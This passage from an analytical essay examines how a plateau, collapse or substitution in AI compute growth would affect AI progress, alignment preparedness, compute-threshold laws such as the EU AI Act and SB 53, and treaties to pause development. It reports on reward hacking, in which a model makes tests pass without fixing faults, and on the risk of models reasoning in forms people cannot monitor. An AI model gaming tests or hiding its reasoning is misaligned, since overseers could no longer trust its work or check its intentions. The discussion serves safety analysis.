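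The effect on overall progress seems much smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data and interviews with its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

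METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, without AI's help the company would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate. But outsiders cannot check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### When progress would sustain itself

In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether such a machine would do so depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

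If AI systems did all AI research, progress on a fixed stock of chips could speed up or slow down, depending on how much more research each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes than the last. Suppose one doubling takes a year. Developers can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take nine months and just under seven months. If each takes three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months.

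AI systems do not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if the product of three factors exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

To estimate the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. They assume that both triple every year, which gives 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On that scale the third factor is about 6.5, so the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research over about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

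The gain appears smaller in the best available data. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025. That is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. This figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because faster engineers do not make experiments run faster. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones.

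The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Estimates of that rate range from a factor of 1.6 a year (Gundlach) to a factor of 10 (Ho). The table shows the threshold at these rates.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.6× | 36% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 10× | 7% |

At Ho's rate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

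*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI development can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and can also progress rapidly without passing it. METR's finding of a near-doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with AI development being on either side of the threshold.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminate the compute that one uses, training becomes only twice as efficient. Amdahl's law describes the same limit for multicore processors. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, such as in making code run faster. They also warn that such gains might speed up progress in programming and mathematics but not in other work.

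### Can researchers replace compute?

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between researchers and compute is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, a lack of compute eventually holds research back, however many researchers there are.

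Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies shifted strongly towards it. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

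But the largest models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as they are. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

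The data are not good enough to choose between these estimates. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. A different ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong, the second one badly. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and training compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

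Evidence from other industries suggests that compute would be a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI argument based on US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, and labour and compute started with equal weight, an unlimited number of researchers could speed it up only about fivefold if compute stayed fixed. That would still be a large acceleration while it lasted.

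But factories may be a poor guide to research, because better researchers can choose more promising experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. OpenAI, which has more direct experience, says compute is one of the factors that limit its progress and may matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks.

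Large numbers of AI researchers also need separate, useful things to do. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams making the same discovery are worth little more than one. Some steps have to wait for the results of others, and more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks its timing will depend partly on how quickly developers improve the tools that divide and coordinate the work.

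### Algorithms that need scale

AI developers may need compute to benefit from better algorithms, as well as to discover them. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes that worked equally well at any scale contributed only a factor of 2.6. Most of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from a few ideas that improved efficiency more each year as compute grew.

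Such methods are also hard to find without large experiments, since they can look unimpressive in small ones. Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, considers the reliability of small tests a central question in the dispute. If they are reliable, AI researchers can try out many ideas with little compute. But if the most important advances show their value only in large runs, a limit on compute also limits how many ideas they can test.

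Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. With T fixed, capability then stays at T², no matter how many AI researchers keep working.

But they also suggest that algorithms may depend on scale partly because developers expected to have more compute each year and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that use existing chips more efficiently. Gundlach and colleagues did not examine reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so their results offer little evidence about the methods behind the most recent progress.

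### Flat or falling compute

The table shows what each view implies if research and training compute stops growing or falls sharply.

| View | If compute plateaus | If compute collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute drives algorithmic progress | Progress continues but keeps slowing | New models fail to beat old ones for a time |
| The best algorithms need scale | Progress slows even sooner | Known methods also become less effective in smaller runs |
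| AI researchers can replace compute, with high returns | Progress accelerates | Progress falls back, then accelerates again |
| AI researchers speed up work, but returns are too low | A burst of progress fades | Fewer AI researchers and experiments make the burst weaker |

On the first view, capabilities could keep improving for a while after compute stopped growing. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and then stays flat. If β is 1, the equations of Whitfill and colleagues imply that time horizons would still double over the next three years, because developers would keep finding better algorithms. On the old trend, time horizons would have grown about 40-fold. If spending stayed flat instead, better chips would keep compute growing, as in the last row of the earlier table of doubling times.

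In a collapse, developers would keep the models they had already trained. If compute fell by half, a new model made with the same methods would have a time horizon 27 per cent shorter than the old one's, so there would be little reason to release it. If compute for experiments also fell by half, developers would need about a year and a half to improve their algorithms enough to catch up, again assuming β is 1. Progress would then resume slowly from the old level.

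If AI researchers could fully replace compute and returns were high enough, the same cut would halve the number of AI researchers, but doubling algorithmic efficiency would restore it. The cut would delay the acceleration but not prevent it, as long as the developer could still afford to run its remaining chips.

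## What would each ending mean for alignment preparedness?

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Alignment preparedness is how much of the necessary research, staff, funding, tests and rules is in place before the systems that need them arrive. A plateau in compute would probably improve preparedness by giving researchers more time. A collapse would also give them more time, but the field could lose much of its funding and political support. Substitution would give them little extra time and could make some safety methods and rules obsolete.

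### Does most of the danger come before a slowdown?

A plateau helps only if dangerous systems arrive after it begins. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that the years before a slowdown are the critical ones. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

AI improves because developers keep adding compute and researchers, and 80,000 Hours expects both to keep growing quickly until at least 2028. After that, chip production becomes the limit. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might support growth of only 20 per cent a year in world chip production from 2029. If chips also improve by 30 per cent a year, AI compute, which now triples each year, would grow by about 50 per cent a year. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five. So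 if AI systems cannot contribute enough to AI research by about 2028 to 2032, the chance that they will be able to in any later year drops substantially.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires, but suppose the amount is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale within some wide range. The chance of reaching it in a given year is then proportional to the logarithm of that year's growth in compute. If growth slows from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the yearly chance falls by 63 per cent, since ln 1.5 is 37 per cent of ln 3. Four years of the faster growth would give the same chance of reaching it as almost 11 years of the slower growth.

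Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a similar argument in a debate quoted in the forum post *What happens if we have another AI winter?*. The cost of the largest training run rose about 300-fold in five years. Another 300-fold rise would bring it to $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. Kokotajlo therefore expects progress to taper off if AI has not radically transformed the economy by then.

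Yet Kokotajlo's own forecast, which Toby Ord reproduces in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, leaves much of the risk for later. It gives a 28 per cent chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for any later date. If such a system has not arrived by early 2033, its chance of arriving in the following four years is 13/(13 + 24), or 35 per cent. The yearly risk therefore falls by a third, from about 15 per cent in the previous term to about 10 per cent. This is a much smaller fall than in the simple model.

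### The case against betting on the early years

People who accept this argument often conclude that safety work should aim to be useful within a few years. But Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that priorities should depend not only on how likely a scenario is, but also on how much good extra work would do if it happened.

The note compares worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more time to build up resources. Effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that pace it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Later funders might also be able to use AI systems as safety researchers, which would let them spend far more money usefully. But governments would have had longer to act, so a private donor's contribution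 would matter less.

Forethought's two authors then separately estimated how well the future would go if people avoided an AI takeover. One rated a 2035 arrival 29 per cent better than one in 2027, and the other rated it 54 per cent better, mostly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 scenario, so work aimed at 2027 has to cut the risk of takeover by 29 to 54 per cent more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. The authors thought experienced researchers could manage this but funders probably could not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

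The percentages are very rough, and the paper acknowledges that its ranking of the scenarios might have been different on another day. Its distinction between labour and money is more convincing, because it depends mainly on how long new organisations take to hire and train people.

Ord objects to betting on any single date. His median for AI that could take over the world, or double the pace of science, is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from three to 100 years away. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that such AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's forecast it would keep only about half. But a project that does ten times as much good as the best short-term alternative is worth starting on either forecast.

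Even 80,000 Hours puts only about 40 per cent on a transformation in the next few years, 30 per cent on a later one before 2036 and 30 per cent on other outcomes, and it says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. Its argument gives good reason to do urgent work first, but little reason to abandon work that takes a decade.

### Would safety research slow down too?

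Extra years are worth less if safety research slows too. Whitfill and colleagues theorize that the compute available for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. If alignment research worked the same way, slower compute growth would slow it in proportion, and researchers would reach each level of AI capability later but no better prepared.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a more hopeful assumption in its economic model of a pause in AI development. In the model, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half depends on the share of compute a developer gives to safety, not on the total amount.

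Suppose a slowdown doubles the time until some dangerous capability from four years to eight. If safety research keeps its pace, researchers will have done twice as much of it by the time the capability arrives. If it slows as much as capabilities do, they will have done no more than they would have without the slowdown. If half of it keeps its pace and half slows, they will have done the equivalent of six years' work instead of four. Nobody has measured which case is most realistic.

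This calculation leaves out one advantage of a plateau. Much alignment research examines finished models, for instance by testing them for deception or tracing how they reach their answers. If a leading model stays in use for three years instead of six months, findings about it remain relevant for longer.

Developers would decide how much compute safety researchers get. Gan assumes that safety receives 5 per cent of a developer's compute. Raising that to 20 per cent would double the speed of the half of learning that depends on compute, so learning overall would be 1.5 times as fast. A developer whose chip stock is growing can raise safety's share without taking chips from other work. In a plateau, the extra chips would have to come from serving paying customers or from research on new capabilities.

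Waiting also has risks. Forethought points out that AI systems too weak to take over could still help someone create a pandemic, and that every extra year at this stage adds to the risk. Gan likewise separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one. A plateau greatly reduces the danger from training stronger models, but the danger from using existing ones remains until safety methods improve.

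### Safety funding in a bust

A collapse in AI investment would probably reduce the money for safety research at the same time. *What happens if we have another AI winter?* cites Benjamin Todd's warning that the wealth of many AI safety donors rises and falls with AI shares. In past technology busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent. A donor with 80 per cent of their wealth in AI companies would lose 46 per cent of their total wealth in such a fall, even if their other investments held their value.

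The nearest documented case is the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. FTX's founders had financed the FTX Future Fund, which had made large grants for AI safety. The fund's staff resigned within days and warned that the fund probably could not keep many of its promises. The collapse is an extreme example because it involved fraud as well as falling prices, but it shows how quickly a field can lose a donor whose money comes from one industry.

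Another forum post, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, argues that donors may lose their money just when safety work needs it most, because AI shares could crash if AI development goes badly. The post also gives the obvious reply that a fall in AI shares would most likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than investors expected, so safety work would be less needed.

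Even after a deep cut in spending on chips, developers would keep the models they had already trained, and total computing capacity could go on rising for a few years. Donors who fund alignment work could therefore lose half their money within months while the systems they worry about became more widely available.

AI companies might also cut their own safety teams, since a company short of cash tends to protect the work that earns revenue. This is conjecture, because AI safety hardly existed as a field during the earlier AI winters. The post on AI winters adds that OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AGI, and that a shortage of money would slow them down without changing that goal.

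### Credibility after a crash

Todd also expects a crash to damage the reputation of people who have warned about AI. Critics could call them alarmists who fell for a bubble, and new laws would seem less urgent. Ord has a similar worry about long delays. If people remember a forecast as a single year and that year passes quietly, they may dismiss everyone associated with it.

A crash could also make regulation easier, because AI companies would have less money for lobbying and fewer politicians would want to defend them. Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929 and passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate accounting after the telecom bust, but both responses protected investors from the kind of harm they had just suffered. A crash in AI shares would create similar pressure for financial rules, but much less for rules on dangerous capabilities that had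 not yet hurt anyone. Both predictions about AI are guesses. Advocates of safety rules can partly protect themselves against a crash by giving ranges of dates for AGI and making a case that does not depend on it arriving soon.

### Could surplus chips speed up a recovery?

An overhang is computing power that developers are not using for AI research but could quickly switch to it. People usually raise overhangs as an objection to pausing AI. If chips pile up during a pause, progress could jump when the pause ends, leaving safety researchers less time than if there had been no pause.

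Ord acknowledges the risk in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview from July 2026, but gives two replies. A long ban could come to seem normal, and fewer investors might then buy chips in the hope that it would end. Governments could also extend the ban to the few companies that make essential chip-making equipment.

A bust might also create an overhang, but a much smaller one than a ban would. If companies kept buying chips during a ban and the world's stock continued to grow 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost 18 times as large after three years. In the earlier example, where spending fell by 78 per cent, the stock was only 1.3 to 1.6 times as large after three years. New owners would also use most of the surplus chips immediately, since running them costs little, so few would sit idle until a recovery.

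Low prices are a more realistic danger. The training run that cost $480 million at $2 per chip-hour would cost $120 million if rents fell by three-quarters. If better algorithms also cut the compute required by two-thirds each year, the cost after two years would be about $13 million. Many more companies, governments and criminal groups could then afford to train a model as capable as those of the boom years, even if nobody was training a better one.

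Telecom networks became very cheap after their bust, which supports the first step of this argument. Whether cheap chips would make AI recover faster is conjecture. Safety researchers could also buy cheap computing power, if they still had money.

### What compute thresholds count

Substitution creates a different problem for safety, because some laws identify risky models by the compute used to train them. These include the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which passed in 2025.

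| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| What counts | Pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data and other work to improve a model before release | The original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes |
| What follows | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the developer must test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical incidents, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework |
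| Compute for running the model | Does not count | Does not count |

Both laws count compute used for reinforcement learning (RL), so a developer cannot avoid them simply by moving compute from pre-training to RL. But the same number of operations can now produce very different capabilities. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then turned it into R1, which matched many of the results of OpenAI's first reasoning model, with only about $1 million worth of compute for RL, according to 80,000 Hours. At the chip prices and efficiency used earlier for RL, $1 million buys less than 10^24 FLOP, so the total stayed below half the threshold despite the major new capability.

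Longer reasoning at run time weakens the thresholds further. According to estimates Ord used, 1,000 times more run-time compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold, could perform like one trained with 50 times the threshold if a user paid for enough reasoning.

Thresholds can also include too many models. At 2024 chip rental prices and typical efficiency, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. If chips' performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, that will fall to $21 million in three years. Epoch AI projected that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make the threshold hard to use. A plateau in spending would not prevent this, because the cost of reaching the threshold would keep falling.

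The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that fail because a measurable stand-in, such as training compute, no longer tracks what lawmakers care about. The EU and California laws both allow for some correction. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year from 2027.

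Compute thresholds still have a practical advantage, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts but can test the model's abilities only after at least part of the training. They work best as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that governments instead identify the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed one would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models and finding new uses for them. Such a rule would still apply if progress came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs, but someone would have to check what developers do inside their own companies.

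### When a new training method changes the problem

The move to RL on tasks with checkable answers also changed which alignment problems mattered. Earlier chatbots got much of their behaviour from RL from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A model can score well in these comparisons by being persuasive or flattering, so researchers looked for ways to help people judge answers more accurately.

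An automatic grader can have loopholes, even though it isn't swayed by flattery. A model trained to fix programs may learn to make the tests pass without fixing the fault, which is called reward hacking. Researchers then need graders without loopholes and ways to detect cheating more than they need better human judges.

The same change had an unexpected benefit, because reasoning models write out long chains of thought, mostly in ordinary language, that researchers can read for signs of bad intentions. Ord thinks this helps safety so much that he wants a ban on AI systems whose reasoning people cannot monitor. A shortage of compute would make this benefit harder to keep. If a model could reach the same answer with less compute by reasoning in a form that people can't read, developers would gain the most from switching when chips were scarce.

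Forethought gives another reason to worry about substitution. Pre-training on human text gives current models a detailed understanding of human values, which a system trained from scratch to win a strategy game would lack. By October 2026, RL used most training compute, according to 80,000 Hours. We don't yet know whether more RL erodes what models learned from text, but safety methods that rely on that learning are most at risk if RL keeps replacing human text.

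### How long could an agreement to pause last?

Governments might also try to gain time by agreeing to limit AI development. Gan's model, published in November 2026, shows why such an agreement could become harder to keep the longer it lasts.

It has two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop research on new capabilities but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capabilities research, it advances through its own work and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so gains from copying shrink as the follower gets closer. Catching up takes 12 months.

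Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, so capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats one year into the pause would therefore need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that cheats after two years would need 5.7. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to respond the longer the pause lasts.

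Inspectors might catch the cheating in time. If they make an average of m discoveries a month and the leader has w months to respond, the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. But inspections cost 27 units for each unit of m, and cooperating is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. The leader therefore needs at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, to respond.

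The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, when the time available falls below 6.9 months. If compute doubles every three months, this happens at month 10.9. Halving the cost of inspections delays it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. A verified promise by both countries to do equal amounts of safety research delays it to month 25.5.

These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs without data, and compute growth in the model does not depend on the pause. In practice, investors would probably buy fewer chips if developers could not use them to train better models. The main result, that the time to respond shrinks as compute grows, depends much less on the exact numbers.

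### The same agreement with slower compute growth

Gan also gives a formula for two equally advanced countries, which makes it possible to try other growth rates. After d months of the pause, the time to respond is

w(d) = (1/γ) × ln(1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd))

γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, and Δ is how many months of full-speed progress would give a cheating country a decisive lead. The table uses a Δ of 12 months and keeps the minimum response time at 6.9 months. Gan calculated the result for a doubling every six months, and the other results use the same formula.

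| Compute growth per year | Doubling time | Agreement worth its cost until |
|---|---|---|
| 16× | 3 months | month 7.8 |
| 4× | 6 months | month 12.4 |
| 2.5× | 9 months | month 17.1 |
| 2× | 12 months | month 21.9 |
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | month 35.5 |
| None | – | no limit |

At 1.5-fold growth, which 80,000 Hours considers possible after 2029, the agreement would last for nearly all of the three-year pause in Gan's example. If compute stopped growing, the response time would stay at 12 months. A collapse would have nearly the same effect, since the stock of chips would grow slowly and then shrink.

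Slower growth could also undermine an agreement. If the leader's compute levelled off first, its rival could catch up. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and copies nothing, catches up in 4.4 months. That is too short for any agreement at the assumed inspection cost. Slower growth might also make governments less worried about AI. When Gan used simulated risks, an agreement was possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4 if full-speed development carried a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, but for only about three days if the chance was 25 per cent, because avoiding a race was worth less. A plateau would give governments more time to negotiate but might make them less willing to pay for inspections.

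Substitution could also make inspections less useful. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, since even developers struggle to check many properties of their models directly. Inspectors who count chips could still track a shift from pre-training to RL or longer reasoning, because both take a lot of compute. They would miss much more if better algorithms let a small, hidden cluster do the work of a large one.

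Cheap ways to verify an agreement may take years to find. Ord gives the example of the US and the Soviet Union, which eventually sawed bombers in half on runways so that the other side could see the pieces. He suggests that rivals could destroy matching numbers of AI chips. They would lose less by doing so after a bust, when chips were cheap.

Negotiators also have to decide how an agreement should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys existing treaties for conditions that could justify relaxing the limits. Gan's results suggest that an agreement should also base the timing of reviews on how much compute the parties have added, because a fixed date could come too late if compute grew faster than expected.

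### Preparing without knowing the ending

A policy is "low-regret" if it is worth having even if the forecast behind it is wrong. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* uses this approach because it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. The table applies the same test to the three ways growth in compute could end.

| Measure | Plateau | Collapse | Substitution | Worth taking under all three? |
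|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit safety funding years ahead and keep it out of AI shares | Supports slow projects | Protects research from the crash | Pays for work on new training methods | Yes |
| Base rules on tested capabilities as well as training compute | Helps when falling costs bring too many models over the threshold | Covers capable models trained cheaply on surplus chips | Covers gains from RL and longer reasoning | Yes |
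| Keep models' written reasoning readable | Prevents developers from giving it up to save compute | Keeps cheaper models easier to monitor | Preserves a safety check as RL grows | Yes |
| Reserve compute for safety research | Protects it from competition with customers | Costs little while chips are cheap | Lets researchers study new methods early | Yes |
| Track chips and inspect data centres | Leaves time to build the system | Follows chips as they change hands | Works poorly if algorithms replace compute | No |
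| Negotiate a pause between rival countries | Could last longer | Could last longer, but may lose political support | Becomes harder to verify | No |
| Found research fields and train new researchers | Has time to pay off | Pays off if funding survives | May pay off too late | No |
| Refine safety methods for today's models | Stays useful for longer | Stays useful for existing models | Can quickly become obsolete | No |
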